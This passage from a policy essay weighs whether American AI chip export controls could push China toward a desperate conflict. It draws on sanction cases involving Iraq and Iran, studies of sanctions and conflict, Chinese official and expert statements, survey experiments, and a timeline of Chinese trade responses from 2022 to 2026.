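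Iraq is a more complicated case. In 1990 Saddam Hussein was deep in debt after a war with Iran, and he accused Kuwait of waging economic war by pumping too much oil and driving down the price. That August he invaded Kuwait, a rich but weak neighbour. The UN then imposed sanctions that damaged Iraq's economy far more than low oil prices had, but he did not invade anyone again. In October 1994 he moved troops towards Kuwait while demanding an end to the sanctions. He pulled them back when the United States sent forces to the region, and a month later he formally recognised Kuwait's border.

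Saddam was probably in a worse position in 1994 than in 1990, but he was more cautious because a gamble had much less chance of success. If desperation alone explained his behavior, he would have been less cautious in 1994.

### Iran under sanctions and under attack

Iran escalated in response to economic pressure, though it chose limited measures. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear programme and began a sanctions campaign he called "maximum pressure". For about a year Iran kept to the agreement's limits, hoping that Europe would make up for some of its losses. In the spring of 2019 the United States tried to stop Iran's remaining oil exports, and Iran announced within days that it would start to exceed the limits.

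That summer, explosions damaged several tankers near the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, and Iran shot down an American drone. In September, drones and missiles hit a Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and briefly halved the country's oil output. The United States blamed Iran for the tanker and plant attacks, but Iran denied responsibility. Iran's president had warned that if his country could not export oil, nobody else in the Gulf would.

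This is some of the best evidence that sanctions can provoke violence. The attacks came soon after Washington moved to cut off Iran's main income, and they hit the same trade that Iran was losing. But Iran's behavior was closer to bargaining than to the last gamble of a state with nothing to lose. It was trying to make the sanctions expensive for other countries. Nobody died in the attacks on the tankers or at Abqaiq, and the denials gave Washington a reason not to respond.

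Bombing led to much more violence. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined in by striking Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel but was more careful with the United States. It gave notice before attacking an American base in Qatar, and it left the Strait of Hormuz open. In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, this time targeting Iran's leaders as well as its weapons. Iran struck targets in several Gulf states and disrupted shipping through the strait, which it had for decades threatened to close. Its drones also damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

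The attacks on data centres matter for the debate about AI because they made commercial computing facilities a target in a war between states. But Iran was responding to an air war on its territory, not to the withholding of chips. It had left the strait open during years of severe sanctions, presumably because closing it would have invited an attack. The attack came anyway in 2026, and the threat of one could then no longer deter Iran.

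Sanctions may still have contributed to the war indirectly. As the pressure increased, Iran expanded its uranium enrichment, partly to have something to trade in negotiations. That gave Israel and the United States a stronger reason to attack, and they decided to destroy what Iran had built up. Iran never launched a desperate assault on the countries that imposed the sanctions.

### Sanctions and armed conflict in large samples

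A few famous cases cannot show how often sanctions lead to fighting, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many countries. In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) asked whether sanctions replace military force, by showing that the sender is serious, or make it more likely. They found that force became more likely after sanctions, especially when the sender was a democracy. They argue that democratic leaders commit themselves in public but prefer sanctions that cost their own voters little. Such sanctions do not convince the target that the leader is serious, and the public commitment then makes it hard for the leader to back down.

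This seems to support the warning about chip controls, but the main problem is selection. Governments impose sanctions on countries with which they already have serious quarrels, and those countries are more likely to fight anyway. To see how large the distortion can be, suppose 1,000 friendly pairs of countries each have a 1% chance of a military dispute per year, while 100 hostile pairs each have a 10% chance. Sanctions exist in 10 of the friendly pairs and 40 of the hostile ones, and have no effect on the risk.

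| | Pairs | Expected disputes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sanctions | 50 | 4.1 | 8.2% |
| Without sanctions | 1,050 | 15.9 | 1.5% |

Disputes would be more than five times as common where there were sanctions, even though the sanctions caused none of them. Researchers try to correct for this by including past disputes, alliances and military strength in their models, but they cannot measure everything that makes two governments hostile.

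Selection also affects which targets appear in the data. Governments willing to give way often do so when threatened with sanctions, so none are imposed. The targets that do face sanctions are unusually stubborn and may be readier to fight whether or not anyone restricts their trade.

Even if sanctions did raise the yearly risk of a militarised dispute from 1% to 5%, there would still be no dispute in 95 years out of 100. Most of these disputes also fall far short of war, because the usual data include threats and displays of force.

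Who attacks whom matters most for the argument about cornered states. Lektzian and Sprecher's result is largely about states that impose sanctions and then use force against the countries they sanctioned. *Sanctioning violence*, a study of pairs of countries from 1914 to 2000, found that a country under sanctions was also more likely to face military action from states that had taken no part in them. Its explanation is that sanctions mark a country as an acceptable target. In both findings the sanctioned country is mainly the victim, as Iran was in 2026. The fear about chip controls, however, is that China would strike first, as Japan did.

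## How Chinese leaders and analysts read American AI restrictions

On 6 March 2023, five months after the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips, Xi Jinping told delegates to a political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023) called the remark an unusually blunt rebuke from a leader who had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public.

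If Xi meant what he said, he believes that Washington wants to stop China's rise. But the argument's second premise holds only if he also believes that the restrictions could end the Communist Party's rule or China's independence. Outsiders have no record of the leadership discussing this in private, so they must infer the leaders' views from speeches, the writing of Chinese experts, experiments with ordinary citizens, and Beijing's actions.

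### What officials say in public

In March 2023, Xi Jinping complained that American policy had brought "unprecedented severe challenges" to China's development. He added that the country must "have the courage to fight", according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2023). AFP's *China's Xi Jinping slams US-led 'suppression'* (2023) reports the speech alongside the chip sanctions and Xi's call for private companies to become more self-reliant. In *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy that poses 'unprecedented, severe challenges'*, McDonald (2023) treats the complaint as sincere and reports that Chinese leaders think the United States is trying to sabotage their country.

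They may well think so. But China's economy had grown by only 3% in 2022, largely because of the government's own Covid lockdowns, and Xi was addressing worried business people, so he had good reason to blame foreigners. His willingness to make the accusation in public was new, but the speech doesn't show how much of it he believed.

Xi has come closer to talking about survival in other statements. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, quotes him calling innovation and less dependence on foreign technology "vital to the survival and development of our nation". From 2020, he and other officials also urged the country to prepare for worst-case scenarios. These warnings came before the 2022 controls, and Xi was arguing for a domestic programme. Leaders tend to call such programmes vital, and Xi has spoken almost as gravely about grain.

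Since 2014 the party's security doctrine has treated "political security", meaning the security of the regime and the socialist system, as fundamental. Economic security is the foundation, and military and technological security are among the supports. A May 2025 government white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, repeats this ranking. The doctrine now covers about twenty kinds of security, including food, the seabed and AI itself, so an official says little by calling chips a security matter and would say more by calling them a matter of political security.

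Xi has made that connection for the internet. In August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden began revealing how American intelligence agencies used American technology companies, Xi told propaganda officials that hostile Western forces had always tried to bring China down through the internet. He said that whether China could win there directly affected its ideological and political security. The internet could threaten the party directly, by carrying foreign ideas to Chinese citizens or helping them organise. Chips do not, and officials mostly discuss them in terms of dependence and development.

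When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, he named four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and China's right to development. Chinese officials usually put chip controls under the last. The list gives development the same formal status as the political system, which supports the view that Beijing sees the controls as a threat to its survival, but it also keeps the two separate. About two weeks later, Washington tightened the chip controls again. Beijing responded by restricting exports of several minerals, a much milder reaction than most people would expect if Taiwan declared independence.

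Recent official language has been milder still. On 17 November 2026, a day after Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips, China's Ministry of Commerce said it firmly opposed the measure. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the ministry said the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted global supply chains. A commerce ministry would probably talk about trade even if the leadership were terrified. But a frightened government that wanted to deter further restrictions would have a reason to warn that it felt threatened, and this statement contained no such warning.

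### What Chinese experts write

Chinese suspicion of American motives is much older than the chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) found that both the public and the elite in China saw President Barack Obama's turn towards Asia as a thinly veiled attempt to restrain or even encircle their country. They saw American marines in Australia, missile defences in East Asia and better American relations with Myanmar the same way. Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known scholars of the United States, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that in Chinese eyes the most serious threat to national security had long been American interference meant to change the political system and undermine the Communist Party.

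Wang's account is the best support in expert writing for the idea that Beijing fears for the regime. But it concerns American policy as a whole, and the interference he had in mind was mostly political, such as support for dissidents and for protests in Hong Kong. Someone who already holds this view of Washington may see chip controls as part of the same campaign or as a separate contest over industry.

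Chinese writing about technology uses the language of strangulation. East Asia Forum's *Embattled China seeks greater technological self-reliance* (2021) reports that Beijing likened American restrictions to a "choke hold" and apparently identified 35 "stranglehold" technologies in which foreign controls could hurt China. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) translates many examples from the Chinese press. In 2018 the science ministry's newspaper compared relying on foreigners for core technology to "begging for alms". In 2019 an official at the Central Party School, which trains senior cadres, said the American government's strategic aim was clearly to curb China's high-tech development.

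One article from 2019 warns of a "crisis of survival", but it is referring to industries and companies that lose access to a key technology, as nearly happened to the telecommunications firm ZTE. Chinese documents also apply the word "chokepoint" to seeds, farm machinery and deep-sea exploration, so the word does not necessarily imply a threat to the party's rule.

By late 2026, analysts quoted in the state-run *Global Times* were describing a problem China could tolerate. In Tao's article, the telecommunications expert Xiang Ligang accepts that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", but thinks China could match or outdo the United States in making practical AI cheap and widely available. Another analyst, Ma Jihua, says that companies that had counted on Nvidia's H200 chips will have to revise their plans, and that a long halt in shipments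 could speed up the move to domestic chips. Chen Jing, of a Chinese research institute, says that Huawei and Cambricon processors can already handle many of the tasks involved in running existing models.

All of these writers work under censorship. An analyst who thought China was losing disastrously, or who favoured bombing a data centre, would have trouble saying so in *Global Times*. Their articles are better evidence of what the party wants people to think than of what the writers believe. Periodicals for party members are slightly more informative, because officials have less need to bluff foreigners in them, but they are also partly meant to tell cadres the party line.

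### Experiments with ordinary citizens

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers, rather than the propaganda department, choose the questions. The most relevant one appears in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek. It used parallel surveys in China and the United States to examine the common advice that rivals should try to see things from the other side's point of view.

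*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes how Kertzer and his colleagues surveyed people in China and the United States in 2016 about two imaginary confrontations, one in the South China Sea and one near Hawaii. Respondents in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. This difference was larger in China, where respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones.

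Some respondents first had to consider how the other side saw the situation. This made Americans more supportive of answering a conciliatory step with another, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate after the United States had backed off. The Chinese respondents tended to see an American concession as a sign of weakness, and when they imagined the American point of view, they apparently imagined a hostile one.

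If Chinese leaders think the same way, an American decision to relax a chip rule could encourage them to push harder. But granting an export licence is a different kind of concession from turning a warship round in a confrontation. The surveys also took place before Washington cut off ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019, and years before it restricted AI chip exports to China as a whole.

*Patriotism or Pressure?*, a 2025 preprint, reanalyses data from perspective-taking experiments in the two countries and concludes that the exercise reduces support for escalation, while nationalism consistently increases it. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because an average can hide opposite reactions. If perspective-taking lowered support for escalation by 10 points among Americans and raised it by 6 points among an equal number of Chinese respondents, support would fall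 by 2 points overall. Anyone who wants to know how Beijing might react needs the Chinese result by itself.

*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports surveys of people in China and the United States in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, after the chip controls. Bell and Quek tried to calm respondents by reminding them of one of four things that scholars think should make rivals less afraid: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's precautions alarm the other. None of these reminders easily reduced the sense of threat. A short prompt in a questionnaire is a weak treatment, though, and years of consistent behaviour might do more.

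Fear also appears in games played for money. In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play a game in which each player could strike the other first. A strike in such games costs the attacker something, so it makes sense mainly for someone who expects to be hit. Chinese students struck Americans and Japanese more often than they struck other Chinese.

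Abbe cites an experiment in Zhejiang province in which students played a money-sharing game with no foreigners involved. Asking them to take their partner's perspective made them send more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. Competition seems to change what people see when they take someone else's perspective, in China as in the West, which weakens any explanation based on Chinese culture alone.

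Politburo members do not take part in surveys, but Kertzer has shown elsewhere, by comparing 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, that scholars tend to exaggerate the difference between the two. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that Chinese leaders would interpret an ambiguous American move as hostile. They are much weaker evidence on whether those leaders would consider it a threat to the regime, because nobody asked participants that question, and a survey firm in China would be unlikely to get permission to ask it.

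### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

China's efforts to make its own technology are a different kind of evidence because they cost money. American critics of the controls say that Washington drove China to build its own chip industry, while supporters reply that Beijing had already decided to build one.

Supporters can point to a long record from before October 2022. The party has used the slogan of self-reliance since the 1930s, for policies that ranged from near-isolation to buying whole factories abroad. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014. China-US Focus recounts that Beijing launched its *Made in China 2025* industrial plan in 2015 and a national AI plan in 2017, and that the five-year plan of March 2021 put unprecedented emphasis on technological self-reliance.

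Tan, Dallas and their co-authors Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that this record leaves out what changed over time. Until about 2013, they say, China welcomed foreign research centres and saw international cooperation as the quickest way to develop its own technology and catch up. Government agencies also disagreed with one another. The commerce and foreign ministries tended to favour openness, while the army and the main planning agency worried more about security. Tan and colleagues think it took two shocks from the United States to make these agencies agree.

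To test this, they collected 482,220 articles published in official Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021 with the words for innovation, science or technology in their titles. They then counted terms about technology security, such as "network security" and "data sovereignty", and terms about decoupling, such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance".

Security terms rose sharply after Snowden's revelations began in June 2013 and stayed high. Decoupling terms took off in April 2018, when Washington barred ZTE from buying American components. Before then, only security-focused publications had shown much interest in decoupling, and only occasionally. Afterwards the terms spread to general, economic and industrial newspapers, while talk of international cooperation levelled off and fell. *Why China is going it alone on technology*, Farrell's own summary in Programmable Mutter, says Beijing started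 to pay real attention to technological risk when it discovered what the United States could do.

Tan and colleagues also examined documents from the party's Central Committee, the legislature and the cabinet, because newspapers can repeat slogans that officials ignore. The documents show similar jumps. New institutions followed, including a leading group on network security in 2014, chaired by Xi, and a party commission on science and technology in 2023.

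The timing does not fit very well with the objection that Xi, who became party leader in November 2012, would have closed China off anyway. Press coverage did not change when he took over, and in March 2013 he was still urging scientists to expand exchanges with foreign countries. He began to talk regularly about network and information security only in August, during the Snowden affair. Tan and colleagues accept that his ambitions for national greatness also shaped the response.

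The method has limits. Chinese newspapers print what the party wants, so a surge of articles shows that leaders decided to push a message but does not prove why. The ZTE ban also came in the same few months as President Trump's first tariffs on Chinese goods, so their effects are hard to separate. Most importantly for the chip debate, the data end in December 2021, ten months before the controls on AI chips.

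So the study supports critics of American technology restrictions in general more than critics of the 2022 controls. China had already turned towards self-reliance by the time Washington restricted AI chips, partly because of earlier American actions. ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025) gives a similar chronology, in which the ZTE case alarmed Beijing and the controls of 2022 and 2023 intensified the push for self-reliance. On this evidence, the AI controls sped up that push and probably made it harder to reverse, but did not start it. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, finds that Chinese industrial and science policies multiplied in the decade after 2015. Lifting one set of chip rules would be unlikely to make Beijing abandon them.

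### Danger to the regime, or expensive obstacle?

Most of what Chinese officials say is compatible with two interpretations of Beijing's view, which differ over how much time Chinese leaders think they have. In both, the leadership resents American AI restrictions as an attempt to stop China's rise. In the first, it concludes that falling behind in AI could bring down the party, while in the second it expects the attempt to do some harm but fail.

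Spending on self-reliance fits either interpretation, but the pace of the programme is slightly more informative. Segal (2021), in *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance*, described a complex effort that would take many years and aim for better control over China's own supply chains, since complete self-reliance was out of reach. In October 2025 the party's leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. The wording sounds urgent, but it appeared in the outline of a five-year plan, which listed chips alongside machine tools and scientific instruments.

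Beijing has discouraged or limited purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed their sale. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American rules for China. Washington stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Within weeks, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws, and officials were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. When Washington cleared the much more powerful H200, Chinese customs at first turned it away, but the authorities later let selected companies buy some.

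Whether China benefits from refusing American chips depends on the time horizon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that buying freely would give China 30% more compute for two years but weaken demand for domestic chips so much that it had 20% less in each of the following eight. A government that expected AI to settle the balance of power within two years would buy every chip on offer. One planning for the whole decade might well refuse, because buying would lose it more compute than it gained. Beijing behaved more like the government planning for the decade.

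China may have given up less by refusing the H20 than it appears. The H20 was a weakened chip, and Chinese companies could still rent better ones abroad or buy smuggled ones. Some officials may also have wanted to show Washington that China would not beg. And a government can fear dependence because it fears its rival, as Copeland's theory of trade expectations suggests. Even so, a leadership that thought the regime's survival depended on having enough compute by 2027 would have been reckless to refuse any.

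How Chinese leaders read the restrictions therefore depends heavily on whether they expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and think that whoever builds it first will dominate. Some Chinese technologists are ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made artificial general intelligence his company's goal, and said in 2024 that the company was held back by the embargo on advanced chips, not by a lack of money. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, talked about building superintelligence.

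The leadership's public plans emphasize practical uses of AI. The Politburo called for attention to artificial general intelligence in April 2023, but at its study session on AI two years later, Xi stressed practical applications and self-reliance. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. This focus on adoption suggests that the leadership does not expect one breakthrough to be decisive. In November 2026, Xiang Ligang was still judging the race partly by cost and availability.

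China may be emphasizing cheap, widespread AI over the largest model because it is short of compute. Beijing might also be hiding its intentions. CSIS, imagining how a Chinese planner might think, suggests that he would conceal both strengths and weaknesses, and might set public targets that were ambitious but not threatening. It cites as a possible example China's plan for a national computing network of 300 exaflops (a measure of calculating speed) by 2025, about a thirtieth of what CSIS estimated five leading American AI companies would have by the end of 2024. But this is an American's reconstruction of Chinese thinking, and a suspicious reader can treat any modest target as a trick.

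Xi's choice of who runs the chip effort is a small clue that he may see it as less vital to the party's hold on power than network security. He chaired the 2014 group on network security, a field he had linked to political security. CSIS reports that he gave the 2023 science and technology commission, which oversees the chip effort, to Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the only trained engineer on the party's top committee. Ding is senior and was a sensible choice, but Xi has tended to keep for himself the bodies he thinks matter most to the party's hold on power.

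Beijing's behaviour as a whole suggests that it sees the controls as an expensive obstacle imposed by a hostile power. There is strong evidence that it believes Washington wants to hold China down, but only weak evidence, mostly general statements about American hostility, that it expects this to endanger the regime soon. Its view could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to share the American forecast of a short and decisive AI race.

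### What private records would have to show

Historians know how Japan's leaders saw the oil embargo because records of their meetings survived, and those records show what the leaders expected to happen if they waited. Chinese records would settle most of the dispute over how China's leaders see American AI restrictions, but only if they also showed such expectations.

Another private speech about containment would add little evidence that Chinese leaders fear regime collapse. Convincing evidence would have to show them discussing how an American lead in AI could lead to the party's fall and estimating when the gap would become impossible to close. It would also have to show them treating waiting as dangerous. For example, they might ask the armed forces for options linked to chips or AI, or their expectations of American AI might lead them to accept a risk over Taiwan that they had previously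 refused.

If Chinese leaders saw the restrictions as an obstacle rather than a threat to the state's survival, government records would contain arguments over subsidies, forecasts of when Huawei might catch up, and complaints from technology companies about having to use worse chips. They might also show officials offering to drop their objections to a chip rule in return for lower tariffs, or privately welcoming the controls because these forced reluctant companies to buy Chinese chips.

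The records might also show that Chinese leaders disagree, or that they have never discussed superintelligence at length. Even minutes of their meetings would need careful reading, since officials who speak in front of Xi have reason to sound tougher or more confident than they are.

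## What China has done in response since 2022

Outsiders cannot read the minutes of Chinese leadership meetings, but China's responses to American restrictions are public and their dates are known. These responses are evidence of whether China has behaved like a state with nothing to lose.

Such a state would make moves that were unlikely to work and that risked something it still had, such as its export markets or peace with the United States. It would care little whether it could reverse them. Examples would include a destructive cyberattack on American data centres and a permanent end to trade with every country that enforces the chip controls. A licence requirement would not qualify, because officials can start granting licences whenever they like.

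Milder replies fall into four groups. A state can absorb the loss, or work around it by smuggling, renting or making a substitute. It can also match the restriction with a similar one of its own, as when China withholds minerals because the United States withholds chips, or escalate by carrying the dispute into a new domain.

### From silence to minerals, 2022 to 2024

The controls of 7 October 2022 cut China off from the best AI chips and the machines for making them, yet Beijing's response was its weakest of the period. It complained to the World Trade Organization that December, and its diplomats warned of consequences, but it did not retaliate for months. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House, says the controls surprised Chinese officials, who needed time to work out a response. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider,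 recalls reports that Beijing thought it could solve the problem by itself.

China began to retaliate in 2023, after Japan and the Netherlands had announced their own limits on chipmaking tools. Allen described three moves. Chinese antitrust officials held up mergers involving American chip companies, including Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli firm Tower, which Intel abandoned in August. In May, regulators barred the American memory maker Micron from China's critical infrastructure. They cited cybersecurity, but according to Allen, Chinese diplomats privately admitted that it was retaliation. In July, Beijing announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would need licences.

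None of this did much damage. Micron could still sell to most of its Chinese customers. Mining companies elsewhere can produce both metals as by-products of aluminium and zinc, and several chip companies expected no material effect. Allen thought China meant the mineral licences as a warning to Washington that it could do the same with rare earths.

Later exchanges were faster. Washington tightened its chip rules on 17 October 2023, and three days later Beijing announced that it would require export licences for some kinds of graphite, which battery makers need. On 2 December 2024, Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use in large amounts, and blacklisted about 140 companies. The next day Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

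Meanwhile, Chinese companies were finding ways round the controls, and Allen considered this more important than the retaliation. BIS had fewer than 600 employees to police controlled American exports worldwide. McGuire says many of the processors in Huawei's AI chips were made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and then reached China illegally. Renting was even easier, because American rules allowed Chinese companies to hire top Nvidia processors by the hour from data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere until November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*).

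### Rare earths and the truce

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use some of them to make very strong magnets for car motors, missiles and hard drives. In 2023, Allen put China's share of world capacity at more than 60% for mining and more than 80% for refining.

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country. Two days later, China announced a matching tariff on American goods, blacklisted 27 American companies, and began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The requirement applied to buyers in every country, and officials were slow to grant licences. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May.

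Beijing escalated into a new domain when it responded to Washington's tariffs by withholding materials that American factories could not quickly replace. McGuire points out that the tariffs were themselves a far bigger step than anything Washington had done before.

The two governments agreed in May to cut tariffs for 90 days, but China's magnet exports remained slow. Washington then restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. After talks in London in June, China issued licences faster and the United States lifted the new restrictions. In July Washington also let Nvidia resume sales of its weakened H20 chip. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the decision was part of the deal on magnets.

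A larger confrontation followed that autumn. The American blacklist, the Entity List, had applied only to companies it named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed the right to require licenses for foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It singled out materials for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

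China had copied an American method, since the United States already controlled foreign-made chips that depended on American technology. But the scale was new, because China was claiming authority over products that companies in countries such as Germany and South Korea sold to each other. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on critical software from 1 November.

He imposed neither, and on 30 October he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended the 50% rule for a year. China suspended the October rare-earth rules and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also agreed to buy soybeans and crack down on chemicals used to make fentanyl. China's April 2025 licensing requirements for rare earths stayed in place, as did the American controls on advanced chips.

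| American measure | Chinese reply | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022: controls on AI chips and tools | Trade complaint; smuggling and renting | Absorbing, working around |
| Early 2023: Japan and the Netherlands join | Micron ban; gallium and germanium licences | Matching |
| Oct 2023: tighter chip limits | Graphite licences | Matching |
| Dec 2024: limits on memory chips, 140 firms blacklisted | Ban on three minerals to the US | Matching |
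| Apr 2025: tariffs | Matching tariff; licences for seven rare earths | Matching, then a new domain |
| Jul 2025: H20 sales resume | Officials discourage purchases | Absorbing |
| Sep 2025: 50% rule | Worldwide rare-earth rules | Matching, on a much larger scale |
| Jan 2026: H200 licences | Refusal, then limited purchases | Absorbing |
| Nov 2026: limits on remote access | Threat of countermeasures and call for talks | Undecided |

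China's replies became stronger as its leverage grew, as one would expect from bargaining rather than desperation. Desperation should have produced the harshest reply when China lost the most computing power, yet China barely responded to the October 2022 controls, which took away a great deal. It responded most strongly to a general tariff and a rule about subsidiaries, at a time when it had learned how much damage a magnet shortage could do.

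Schneider suspects, however, that Beijing did not yet understand in 2022 what it was losing. If so, its silence is weak evidence of how it would react to a loss it did understand.

### A buyer that refuses

China was reluctant to buy the H20 even though it was short of computing power. McGuire thinks this was a negotiating ploy by officials who had noticed how eager Washington was to sell and were holding out for something better. He argues that demand was so high that Beijing could have guaranteed a buyer for every Chinese-made chip and still imported H20s. He also doubts that officials feared hidden flaws in the H20, since they still seemed to want Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which could contain the same flaws.

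The offer did improve when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. But he had several reasons to do that, including pressure from the company, and China then limited its purchases of the H200 too.

McGuire also suggests that China may be refusing chips because its leaders overestimate their own industry. In an authoritarian system, he says, officials have little incentive to show Xi figures suggesting that China will fall further behind. A government that refuses chips as a tactic can change course when it needs to, but one that refuses them by mistake may unexpectedly find that it needs them, perhaps when Washington is no longer offering any.

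### Truce and skirmish in 2026

Both sides kept adding restrictions despite the truce. In May 2026 Washington moved to close a loophole that had let the overseas units of Chinese companies obtain restricted chips. In June, Guangming Online's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reported that China had banned exports of goods with military uses to ten more American companies linked to the armed forces. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that tracks trade controls, describes a package from 5 August in which China responded to American measures with stricter reviews of drone exports to the United States, sanctions on seven American firms and a security investigation into imported printers and copiers. China's measures are targeted, and Beijing could reverse most of them by issuing a notice.

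On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Their official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), is a draft that was open for public comment until 15 November, so the headline of Chan (2026), *China implements restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, is premature. The only part that took effect immediately was a requirement to register before exporting any technology on the list.

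The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and require a licence for 26. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the thresholds in the annex. A model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or ranked in the world's top ten. Some AI chip designs and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 chips would also need one. The 10²⁶ figure also appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide American licensing scheme from January 2025 that Washington never enforced.

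The draft would still allow a lot of business. In answers to reporters the same day, MOFCOM said that a Chinese company could keep selling access to a restricted model over the internet, and that companies releasing models openly would get automatic licences. It described the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. American officials say much the same about their own controls, and Washington has no more reason to believe China's assurance than Beijing has to believe the American one.

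This draft is the Chinese response most similar in kind to the American AI controls. It would do little immediate harm to the United States, whose leading developers do not depend on Chinese models. It may be more useful to China as something to trade. The previous revision of the same list, which covered gallium extraction and battery technology, began as a draft on 2 January 2025, and MOFCOM put it into force on 15 July. At that pace, the AI restrictions would become final in late April 2027, leaving plenty of time to negotiate.

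Both governments were still extending the truce in early November. American and Chinese negotiators had met in September, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) kept the 50% rule on hold until 10 January 2027. The day BIS issued that extension, China extended its suspension of export bans on 16 of the companies it had blacklisted in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also extended its suspension of the penalties on the other 11.

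### The November rule

A week later, on 16 November, Washington issued its rule on remote access, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen for a summit that Xi was hosting. The rule's licence requirement covers data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from any country under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the restrictions will undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models.

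The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Another part of the rule tightens checks on chip factories that make advanced processors for foreign designers.

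The rule's reach is limited because BIS will consider applications case by case and systems that recommend products or videos do not count. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. But it refers to "super intelligence" chips throughout, because an executive order required agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Although only the name has changed, the new term could help persuade a suspicious Chinese official that Washington is trying to keep China out of a decisive race.

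Beijing objected the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carries the commerce ministry's statement in English. The statement called for consultation and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests". Chinese ministries use this grave-sounding phrase in many ordinary trade disputes. The threat was conditional and came with an invitation to talk, which is what Schelling would have expected from a government trying to bargain.

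Washington did persist, and on 23 November BIS filed a notice adding seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. Six belong to or are linked with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators had been examining since 2024. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies the seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. BIS will normally refuse licences to send the seven companies any item it regulates. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion in the rule but did not say that any diversion had happened.

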